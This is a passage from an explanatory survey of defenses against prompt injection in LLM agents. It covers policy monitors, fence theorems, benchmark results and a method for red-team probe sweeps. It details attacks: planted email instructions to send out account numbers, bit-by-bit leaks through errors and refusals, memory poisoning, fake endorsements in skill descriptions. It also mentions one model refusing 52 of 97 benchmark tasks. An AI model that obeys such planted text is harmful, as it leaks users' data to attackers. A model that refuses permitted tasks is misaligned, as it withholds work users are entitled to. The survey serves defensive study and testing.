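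Some code has to enforce the rule. Security engineers call that code a reference monitor and expect it to check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. These requirements help identify the weak points in newer designs. A monitor isn't checking everything if data can leak without passing through it, and it is harder to verify if a language model writes its rules.

### Rules for each tool call

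A runtime monitor can also check calls without tracking labels. In Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule for the copy to Anna might look like this:

`allow send_mail when { to == "anna@company.com" }`

Before each call, Progent uses ordinary code to check for rules that forbid it, then for rules that allow it. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. The planted instruction to mail the account number to the sender fails because the rule doesn't allow that recipient. The attacker's bank details can still be sent in Anna's summary, because the rule doesn't restrict the message body.

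Writing rules by hand for every possible request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has seen no untrusted text at that stage. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy, `P'`, to replace the current one, `P`. Progent applies it automatically only if

`A(P') ⊆ A(P)`

where `A` is the set of calls that a policy allows. A solver for logical formulas checks this condition. If the new policy would allow even one additional call, somebody has to approve it.

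Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a to-do list from Alice requires, which a planner can't plan in advance. Progent handles the request as follows:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. Reading mail and posting to Slack are new permissions, so they require approval.
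3. The agent finds out the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy to messages sent to that name, which needs no approval.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects the addition, and the approver can refuse.

Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval. This doesn't protect a user who approves everything, and a developer can configure Progent to approve everything automatically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks on the text that the user reads and attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

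Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, use a few coarse ratings instead of detailed rules, and give each rating to a different authority:

- Scope: the deployment's policy lists the tools that the agent may use.
- Intent: whoever starts the task sets a ceiling, from 0 for observing to 2 for an explicit override.
- Impact: the tool's author rates each kind of call, with 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting.
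- Clearance: an outside service approves or refuses access to the particular resource.

A call has to pass three tests:

`t ∈ S`

`I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c_s)`

`C(t, p, u) = allow`

Here `t` is the tool, `p` its arguments, `u` the user, `S` the scope, `I` the impact, `σ` the intent, `c_s` a cap on that tool, and `C` the clearance service's answer. If a user asks KAIJU to delete a test file but the task's intent is only 1, the second test fails because deletion has an impact of 2.

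A request to summarize an email could run at intent 0, so the monitor would block a planted instruction to send mail. Fetching a web page is as hard to rate in KAIJU as in DRIFT. If the tool's author counts fetching as reading, its impact is 0, and only scope or clearance could stop it. These checks matter a great deal in KAIJU because the plan isn't completely fixed. A model reviews results as they come in and can add steps, which injected text might influence. The main experiment compares speed on 40 queries, so it provides no evidence about attacks.

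### Refusals, errors and timing

When Progent blocks a call, by default it gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else. Guerin and Guerin object that an injected agent can use these messages to work out the policy's limits. KAIJU reports to the model only that a step failed, without distinguishing a refusal from an ordinary fault.

Chinaei shows how a refusal can itself leak information. An attacker plants text instructing an agent to read a file of passwords, and the monitor refuses with "permission denied" instead of "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent then emails this fact to the attacker in a short message that contains nothing from the file. An attacker could repeat this with many file names to map what the system protects.

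A label system that tracks only the data that tools return misses this leak, because the refused call returned none. FIDES would stop the message if the developer required a trusted decision for all outgoing mail, because the agent had already read planted text. The permitted-flow policy alone might not stop it, because the refusal doesn't add a secret to the label.

Chinaei's own monitor, ARM, records every refusal and treats the next call as possibly influenced by it. Nobody can see what the model inferred from a refusal, so ARM is deliberately overcautious and may flag harmless calls. In a small test with three prepared attack scenarios, ARM blocked all three attacks and a simpler tracker blocked none. The test shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

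Errors and delays can leak information in a similar way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers a program that raises an error only when a secret meets some condition, so each run reveals one bit. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so 27 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. To prevent such leaks, a developer can return errors as ordinary values, make success and failure follow the same steps in the same time, and run tool calls on a fixed schedule.

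A fixed plan can also leak private data through its branches. Dongol describes a plan that gives a quarantined model an outsider's email and the user's private notes, then sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes a label check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes. FIDES guarantees only that protected data won't flow directly into the wrong call. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on a secret. They rejected it because the agent could then hardly use any publicly visible tool after reading something private. CaMeL's designers intended its strict mode to close this route by also labeling values with the conditions that led to them.

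### Relative security

Dongol's PlanTERS is a set of computer-checked proofs about agents that plan first. Noninterference is too strict here as well. For example, a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free reveals private data on purpose. The criterion in PlanTERS is therefore whether an injection lets the attacker learn anything more than the task already reveals.

To answer this, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs, `r1` and `r2`, in which the attacker sends the same text and sees different results because the user's secrets differ:

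`Act(r1) = Act(r2)` and `Obs(r1) ≠ Obs(r2)`

`Act` is what the attacker sends, and `Obs` is what the attacker observes. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever an injection lets the attacker distinguish two secrets, some text sent to the reference agent would also let the attacker distinguish them.

In the earlier example, Alice's summarizing agent reads an email with an instruction to fetch a web address that includes her account number. If the number is 1111 in one run and 2222 in another, the agent fetches two different addresses and the attacker can tell the runs apart. The reference agent fetches nothing in either run, so the original agent isn't relatively secure. The corrected version is secure because the monitor refuses the fetch and the attacker sees nothing.

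Suppose instead that Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. PlanTERS counts this as secure, since the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send that.

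### The fence theorem

A fence withdraws certain tools once the agent has read untrusted text. Dongol proved that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, does so at the first untrusted read, and never gives one back.
- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
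- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but not their exact timing or the requests that the monitor refuses.
- The run comes to an end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not be able to keep obeying injected instructions forever.

The theorem also assumes that trusted code carries out the plan, and that every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor.

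The proof matches each step of the agent with a step of the reference agent. When the model requests an injected call, the fence has already withdrawn the tool. The monitor refuses the call without changing anything the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait. The other steps come from the plan and are the same for both agents, so the attacker sees the same calls from each.

As long as its conditions hold, the theorem covers any injected text and any way a model might interpret it, including attacks that nobody has thought of. No benchmark could establish this. Dongol shows that Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, gives no such guarantee. However the text is marked, some possible model would still obey instructions in it, so a developer has to assume that the real model respects the marks.

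Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified all of them. Any remaining doubt is about whether a real application meets the theorem's conditions.

An injection can break the single-call condition by changing the plan's data. Suppose a plan reads a secret, reads an email, and sends the email back to its author. If an injection replaces the stored email with the secret, the plan's final step sends the secret to that author. The fence can't prevent this, because the plan needs the tool that sends mail. Dongol proved that a fence is still enough for longer injected programs if the application discards everything they write and the fence covers their reads as well as their calls.

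An application that handles one request after another must eventually restore the model's tools. If it does so while the model's context still contains an old email, the model may obey instructions in it. Restoring the tools is safe only in a fresh session that retains no untrusted text. Dongol applies this rule to SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a web page or document planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Each new conversation loaded that memory, so no session was fresh. In PlanTERS, the agent becomes secure again if the fence treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

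### Where to put the fence

The plan can include a step that locks the tool for sending mail. Dongol compares three positions for this step in a plan that reads an untrusted email and a secret.

| Fence | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, lock | Leaks: the model can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Leaks: the model can send private data that was already in memory |
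| Early | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Secure against any single injected call |

The middle position can still be unsafe, even though the agent locks the tool before it reads the secret. The agent may already hold private data from an earlier task, and the model can follow the email's instructions as soon as it reads them.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

A rule that stops an agent from sending mail after it reads untrusted text is too restrictive for an agent that has to reply to email. The application can instead ask the user for approval. For example, after the agent reads an email, it sends a reply only if Alice approves it.

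If Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one message, an injected call can use that approval first. The agent then sends private data to the attacker, and the monitor blocks Alice's own reply because her approval is used up. A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness, unless the agent sends the planned message before it reads anything untrusted.

If Alice approves the exact arguments, the monitor allows only the reply that she saw. An injected call that tries to send private data succeeds only if the data is identical to her reply. In that case the attacker still receives one message with the approved text, but it arrives one step early. An attacker who can time each step precisely therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply, while one who sees only the messages learns nothing. Dongol proved this for every injection that tries to send mail, provided the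 model eventually stops obeying the injection.

### What the proofs leave out

PlanTERS covers only leaks. If an injection made the email assistant delete its user's mail, the attacker would learn nothing, so PlanTERS would not flag the attack. The calendar example shows the same gap, because the assistant obeyed the attacker and sent a message Alice hadn't authorized.

Dongol also excludes side channels, multi-agent systems, and planners that make mistakes or that an attacker has influenced. The chain of CaMeL agents that leaked the job applicants' details is therefore out of scope. Ordinary agents are too, because they choose each call as they go and so have no plan for a reference agent to follow. Tools whose replies depend on the agent's request are excluded as well, such as the compromised server in the CARI experiments, which answered coding agents with planted error messages.

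Even within its scope, relative security can allow an injection to leak a secret much faster than the plan would. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and tells them whether they are right, and an injection then makes the agent send the whole number. PlanTERS counts this as secure, because the outsider could already tell any two possible numbers apart by guessing one of them. But the attacker learns in one message what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. A stricter version of the definition rules this out, and the fence theorem still holds under it.

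The comparison also ignores some differences in how many messages reach the attacker. An injection could make the agent send an extra harmless message only when the secret is 0. The attacker would notice the extra message, but the basic version of the definition doesn't compare the run that has it with the run that doesn't.

Finally, a monitor that blocks every call counts as secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. Alice's fenced agent can still do its task, since summarizing an email doesn't require fetching a page. The proof would also hold for an assistant that has to answer the invoice message, even though that assistant could no longer send mail.

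## Do planner-based designs hold up in tests, and what do they cost?

A test of a planner-based design has to count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. These designs do well on both measures in AgentDojo. According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected from the original papers, CaMeL completed 77% of user tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without a defense, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

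However, AgentDojo suits designs that plan first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's result. They built a benchmark in which every task requires such a change.

### Tasks that need a new plan

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals in three settings: shopping, the code-hosting service GitHub, and daily life. Like AgentDojo, it pairs each user task with every attacker goal in its setting, which gives 560 security cases.

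| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks that need replanning | 6 of 97 | 60 of 60 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Average tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |

Each task also contains at least one harmless instruction from a third party that the agent must follow to finish the task. For example, a bank holds any payment above $500 until the customer enters a one-time code from an email. A defense that ignores every instruction outside the user's request will fail these tasks. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

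The table gives the results for GPT-4o, along with those for MetaSecAlign, which is a separate model.

| Defense | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| MetaSecAlign (own 70B model) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Out of 60 tasks, the undefended agent completed 32, DRIFT 18, Progent 4 and CaMeL none. CaMeL also completed none with GPT-5.1, a stronger model. Its planner writes the whole program before any tool runs, so the program can handle the bank's request for a code only if it already includes a branch for that.

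Progent can change its permissions during a run, but the model that writes its policies had trouble choosing the right tools from so many. The model's mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT can add steps to its plan, which probably explains why it completed more tasks than the other two. Three of AgentDyn's researchers also worked on DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

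Other approaches besides planning first also fail here. With the detector PIGuard, which the same three researchers helped build, GPT-4o completed 10% of the tasks, and with Protect AI's detector it completed none. Both detectors wrongly flagged helpful instructions as attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching preserved utility, but 27.6% of attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and 31.2% against Prompt Sandwiching.

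### Why CaMeL's zero shows little

A program that did nothing would get the same scores as CaMeL on AgentDyn, including its 0% attack success rate. An injection can succeed only if the agent reads the planted text and can still act afterward, and an agent that gets stuck on the second step may never open the page that contains it. The 0% rate is therefore no evidence that CaMeL's protection works on these tasks. That evidence comes from its design and from AgentDojo, where it completed most of the tasks.

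DRIFT's 0.8% means more because the agent finished a fair number of tasks. But some of its failed runs may also have ended before the agent reached the injection. A fairer comparison would include only runs in which the agent read the injection.

MetaSecAlign seems to offer the best balance, and Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical defense. But MetaSecAlign's attack success rate of 9.0% is only slightly lower than the 11.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. MetaSecAlign also nearly always failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. AgentDyn's main test used one fixed template from AgentDojo, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often than 9.0% of the time.

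Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against newer models. These are the results for three such models with no added defense:

| Model | Utility without attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

AgentDyn is much better evidence about lost utility than about security. On its numbers alone, a developer would choose an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-4o with any of the planner-based defenses. But the researchers wrote the adaptive attacks by hand, and they think the low attack success rates partly reflect how far attack research has fallen behind.

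The test also left out user confirmation. Agents often stopped to ask for it, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. That makes the runs comparable, but a real assistant could ask its user whether to enter the bank's code.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows about Progent can get around it. The obvious target is the language model that writes Progent's policies, since the rest of the defense is ordinary code. In their setup, this model could widen the agent's permissions during a run as well as narrow them. The adaptive attack described the attacker's action as harmless, necessary and already authorized, to try to get the policy model to permit the tool.

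The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote the policies. The researchers took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each one with every attacker goal in that setting, and ran the full set three times. They left out the travel setting because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops. The utility figures come from runs under attack.

| Setting | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent, fixed attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent, fixed attack |
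|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which succeeded less often on average than the fixed one. The differences involve few cases, however. Successes fell from 13 to 5 in 120 attempts on Slack and rose from 4 to 8 in 216 on banking.

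Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the text less persuasive to the agent. Getting a tool permitted doesn't help an attacker if the agent then ignores the instruction to use it. Weakness in the attack may therefore explain the 2.6% as much as the strength of the defense does.

The workspace setting can't show whether Progent works, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The researchers checked a run to make sure the test wasn't broken, and found that the agent had opened a calendar event containing the injection, ignored it and correctly answered the user's question about appointments. The model could carry out three of the six attacker goals when asked directly. Narisetty and colleagues think a small model tends to keep answering when the user only wants information, while the banking and Slack tasks already require it to send things. Excluding workspace,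 the mean attack success rates would be about 38.7% with no defense, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% under the adaptive attack.

Progent did not reduce the completion rate on banking tasks, but it halved the rate on workspace tasks and more than halved it on Slack tasks. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the policy and then check after each tool call whether to change it.

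Progent's own developers had tried adaptive attacks on its policy model with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, so the two tests agree. Both leave out an important kind of attack, which uses only tools that the policy already allows, for example by changing the account number in a payment the user requested. Narisetty and colleagues also ran no attack that used the model's weights to optimize the text. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, but they describe their result as one small data point, not proof.

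### When untrusted text reaches the planner

Progent's policy model reads tool results by design. In stricter designs, the planner is supposed to see no untrusted text. Two studies from 2026 tested planners that did see some.

In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) built a three-agent system. A planner divides the user's goal into steps, an executor carries them out, and a critic judges whether the plan still serves the goal. The same language model plays all three roles. Before the planner starts, the attacker's text enters its context, disguised as a tool result or a retrieved document. The four types of attack replace the goal, reorder the steps, supply false facts, or redefine the planner's role. Wang ran 3,479 trials on nine models, using a financial report, a medical question, a coding job and a travel plan.

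GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate of the nine models, at 68%, and Wang concludes from this that more capable models are more vulnerable. But this rate counts the plans that the critic flagged as off course or unsafe. An attack that gets past both the planner and the critic counts as a failed attack, so a model can get a high score because its critic is good at detecting damage.

Attacks on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded at most 5% of the time, but the models' plans still changed a great deal. Wang measured this edit distance as the number of changes needed to turn the clean plan into the attacked one, divided by the length of the longer plan. It reached 0.77 for these two models, where 0 means identical plans.

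A model may write a different plan each time it runs, so a changed plan has not necessarily been hijacked. Wang therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B score 200 runs from these two systems on how well the plan matched the user's goal. Clean plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama, so the attacks had moved plans away from the user's goal without the critic rejecting them. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 judged Llama's plans independently, because Llama was scoring its own.

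DeepSeek-R1's plans didn't change under any of the attacks. Wang suggests that its written reasoning protects it, but OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, and its critic flagged at least 38% of attacked plans.

Wang's main defense has a different model write a second plan and flags the first if the two differ too much. It flagged 71% to 89% of the attacked plans from GPT-4o and all of those from Llama. It also flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan under two of the attacks, even though those attacks had changed nothing. The check may therefore often flag unaltered plans because the two models planned differently.

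Even an isolated planner usually reads tool and skill descriptions, which outsiders often write. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested how such descriptions affect a planner's choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash received a user's request and the descriptions and requested permissions of five skills, at least one of them malicious, and had to choose one skill. It did not receive the skills' instructions. The researchers then repeated the test after having the same model rewrite the descriptions in neutral language and remove skills whose permissions had no evident purpose.

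| What the malicious description did | Chosen, original descriptions | Chosen, cleaned descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Made up ratings or endorsements | 68 of 149 (45.6%) | 13 of 149 (8.7%) |
| Made false claims, such as running only locally | 105 of 385 (27.3%) | 0 of 385 |
| Understated the permissions it needed | 20 of 176 (11.4%) | 10 of 176 (5.7%) |
| Copied an honest skill's description | 16 of 162 (9.9%) | 4 of 162 (2.5%) |
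| Ordered the planner to choose it | 9 of 192 (4.7%) | 7 of 192 (3.6%) |

A planner choosing at random from five skills would pick the one malicious skill 20% of the time. Fake endorsements more than doubled that rate, while an explicit command made the planner much less likely to choose the skill. Training seems to have made Gemini resist commands in a description but not advertising. A filter that checks only for injected commands would therefore miss fake endorsements, the most effective method here.

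These rates apply only when a malicious skill has already reached the final five. But in a separate test, an attacker who published several versions of a skill, with descriptions optimized by a language model, got at least one into the final five for 91.8% of requests. The study used a single planner model, so the preference for endorsements may be weaker in others.

If an isolated planner picks a malicious skill because of its description, the skill becomes part of the approved plan. A monitor that only checks whether each call matches the plan will let the skill run.

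### Counting how often a person must approve

The utility figures for planner-based designs may also rest on an unfair comparison. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026) points out that researchers usually require a defended agent to finish tasks alone, then compare it with an undefended agent that nobody would let run alone. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for example, can read files by itself but asks the user before making other tool calls. If a defense can prove some of those calls safe, the user doesn't have to approve them, but ordinary utility scores don't measure this benefit.

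The paper measures it by counting the calls in each run that the security policy can't allow without a person's approval. If `v_i` is that number for task `i`, and there are `n` tasks, then:

`completion rate at k = (number of completed tasks with v_i ≤ k) / n`

`approval load = sum of v_i over completed tasks`

Suppose an email assistant completes one task unaided, completes a second after two approvals, and fails a third. Its completion rate is one-third with no approvals and two-thirds with up to two approvals, and its approval load is 2.

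The researchers also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the security policies and the labels on its data. Before the planner opens a variable that hides untrusted text, it has to give a reason and list the calls it expects to make afterward. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or open it without endorsement if no consequential action will follow. In one run, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email without asking the user, because it only had to display the answer.

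The table gives results for four agents on AgentDojo's user tasks. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call. The second adds labels and needs approval only when a call breaks the policy.

| Agent | GPT-4o: completed with no approvals | GPT-4o: completed with unlimited approvals | GPT-4o: approval load | GPT-5: completed with no approvals | GPT-5: completed with unlimited approvals | GPT-5: approval load |
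|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without human approval as the basic agent did with a person approving everything it asked to do. This is good evidence that these defenses don't make agents useless, at least for tasks like AgentDojo's. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES and needed more approvals, so the extra information seems to help only a model that can plan with it. FIDES's approval load on GPT-4o looks low partly because it excludes failed tasks, and FIDES failed more tasks than any other agent.

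These runs contained no attacks, and the measure assumes that people approve legitimate calls and would refuse injected ones. According to the paper, frequent requests wear people down until they approve without reading. An agent that asks seven times instead of 52 may get more careful answers, but the experiments involved no real users.

Prudentia also costs about four to ten times as much to run on GPT-4o as the basic agent with labels. It averaged 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the AgentDojo setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent. The researchers did not try to reduce the cost, and a few cents may be worth less than a minute of someone's attention.

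Prudentia did even better on WASP, a set of 84 attack cases for browser agents. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. AgentDyn's tasks do require this, and it is unclear how many approvals Prudentia would need to complete them.

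### Extending the separation to several agents

The chain of CaMeL agents that leaked job applicants' details failed because one agent pasted untrusted text into another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved in October 2026 that any system has this weakness if one of its agents can call another and at least one tool returns untrusted data. In such a system, some user request will let that data reach a planner. The proof assumes only that agents can return what a tool gave them and use one call's result in the next.

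Their correction, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents. To test it, they divided the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four specialized agents under an orchestrator. This setup produced 949 attack cases. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The improvement from 0.2% to zero amounts to about nine successful attacks, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them used the route that multi-CaMeL is designed to close. The benchmark's attack text wasn't written for that route, so an attacker who targeted it might succeed much more often against separate copies of CaMeL.

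The utility figures below come from runs with no attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Utility, no defense | Utility, separate CaMeL | Utility, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

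Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it recognized a security test, so its utility figures exclude them.

Stronger models lose less utility here. With Multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 lost about 54 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost about 21. The pattern was less clear on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost 8 points but Fable 5 lost about 20. Even so, these results are far above CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn, mainly because most AgentDojo tasks don't need a new plan partway through.

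For GPT-5.5, the benchmark shows a downside to multi-CaMeL but no benefit, because no attack succeeded even without a defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model needs no protection, since people in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model they tried. Multi-CaMeL could benefit a strong model only by stopping attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

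Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to settle on a plan before seeing any data. In some of the industrial tasks, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for a nearby period instead. The orchestrator's program was already fixed, so it carried on with the wrong data.

Multi-CaMeL works only where each agent gets instructions from a single parent. It doesn't cover agents that share a memory or message each other freely. The interpreter that keeps data out of instructions also has a known gap. If an untrusted condition determines which value a variable receives, the variable may keep its trusted label. The orchestrator could then put that value into another agent's instructions without the interpreter stopping it.

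## How is a sweep of test attacks run and scored?

A sweep is a set of test attacks, called probes, that a tester runs against one application. Each probe has a condition that determines whether the attack succeeded, and the final percentage depends heavily on that condition. In PlanFlip, for example, an attack that got past both the planner and the critic counted as a failure.

The work usually goes in this order:

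1. Fix the target and record its version.
2. Choose the categories of attack.
3. Write the probes, with a harmless marker as the attacker's goal.
4. Set the number of attempts.
5. Run each user task without an attack.
6. Run the probes.
7. Score the results.
8. Read the transcripts.

Testers should settle the first four steps before they see any results. Someone who decides afterward what counts as success, or keeps adding attempts until one works, can produce almost any success rate.

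### Fixing the target

A sweep tests the whole application, so its record should include the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the defenses, and any limit on the agent's steps. It should also include the dates of the runs, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name.

Small changes in the setup can greatly change the result. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied which tool result in the series contained the planted text, how the text was worded, and how many turns the agent could take. Position mattered most. Cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 67% of the successful injections. A sweep that plants all its text in the first result is therefore weak evidence about text that arrives in the fourth.

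For the same reason, testers can't rank attacks by putting numbers from separate tests in one table. In *第二週回顧* ("Week Two Review"), Eric (2026) reports trying several kinds of injection and jailbreak over six blog posts, with different tasks, model settings and success conditions. Eric then reran ten scenarios on one summarizing application, using the same made-up data and the same five seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a model's output), for a total of 50 runs. Eric had predicted that persuasion over three turns would work best, but it never worked. With a hypothetical scenario, the application abandoned its task and revealed data in three of five runs.

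*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October article for the trade site eSecurity Planet, presents an "adaptive, isolated-variable method" from a study of 14 models. Isolating a variable generally means changing one thing between runs, such as the model, and keeping everything else the same. This is difficult with adaptive attacks because the attack text changes with each target, but a tester can still keep the attack procedure the same, including the starting texts, the number of attempts, and what the attacker learns after each one.

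### Writing the probes

Twenty probes can't cover the 450 combinations of delivery, payload, goal and duration, so the tester has to choose routes that an outsider could use. For an email assistant, these might include the body of a message, an attached document and a tool's error message.

As in AgentDojo, each probe pairs a user task with an attacker goal and a test for success. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, notes that this test is usually a program, but some benchmarks add a language model to judge what a program can't check.

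A probe for the email assistant could look like this:

- User task: summarize the message about the unpaid invoice.
- Location: the body of the message.
- Attacker's goal: mail a fake account number to an address that the tester owns.
- Success test: a program searches the outbox for that number and that address.

The fake account number is the harmless marker. Each probe should have its own number, chosen at random so that the agent is very unlikely to produce it by accident. If a number turns up in a later session, the tester knows which probe put it there.

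The marker should resemble what a real attacker wants. Getting a model to print a meaningless word is often easier than getting it to mail out a financial record, so a sweep that counts printed words as successful attacks could make an application look worse than it is. Such a sweep also wouldn't test the mail tool.

Even a well-written probe tests nothing if the agent never reads the planted text, as may have happened when CaMeL got stuck on AgentDyn's tasks. One way to prevent this is to record an agent's work up to the point where the text appears, then have the target continue from there. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested the Beam model this way with 85 recordings from coding agents and personal assistants. Each text had to be planted in a place that a malicious outsider could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. The attacker's goal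 had to be achievable in a single turn.

Replaying a recording can also produce odd behavior, because the target continues from choices that a different model made. This kind of test is a poor fit for a planner that writes its whole program in advance. The report also warns about comparing models because Gray Swan had trained its attacking program against Claude models.

### Proposed, admitted, carried out

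Suppose the planted instruction works on the model, and the email assistant tries to mail the account number to the attacker. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on what happens to the request and on what the tester counts. In September, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, separated three events:

- Proposal: the planner puts forward an action.
- Admission: a security check authorizes the action.
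- Effect: an outside system carries it out.

In one possible transcript, the assistant asks to send the email, the runtime monitor wrongly allows it, and the email is never sent because the mail server is down. The attack counts as a success if the tester scores harmful proposals or admissions, but as a failure if the tester scores harmful effects. The table compares this transcript with three others.

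| What happened | Harmful proposal | Harmful admission | Harmful effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor refused the mail | Yes | No | No |
| The monitor allowed the mail, but the server was down | Yes | Yes | No |
| The monitor allowed the mail, and it went out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The monitor allowed a correct payment, and faulty code then changed the recipient | No | No | Yes |

The last row follows an example from Zheng and Yang. A check approves a payment request that identifies the merchant by a short name. A later component then replaces that name with the attacker's bank account number. The planner's proposal contained nothing wrong, so a tester who counted only proposals would miss the theft.

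A sweep should report both the number of harmful proposals, which is the best measure of how well the model resists injection, and the number of harmful effects, which shows whether the application as a whole protected its user. Zheng and Yang use harmful effects as their main measure and don't test the model's resistance, because they assume in every attack that the attacker already controls the planner.

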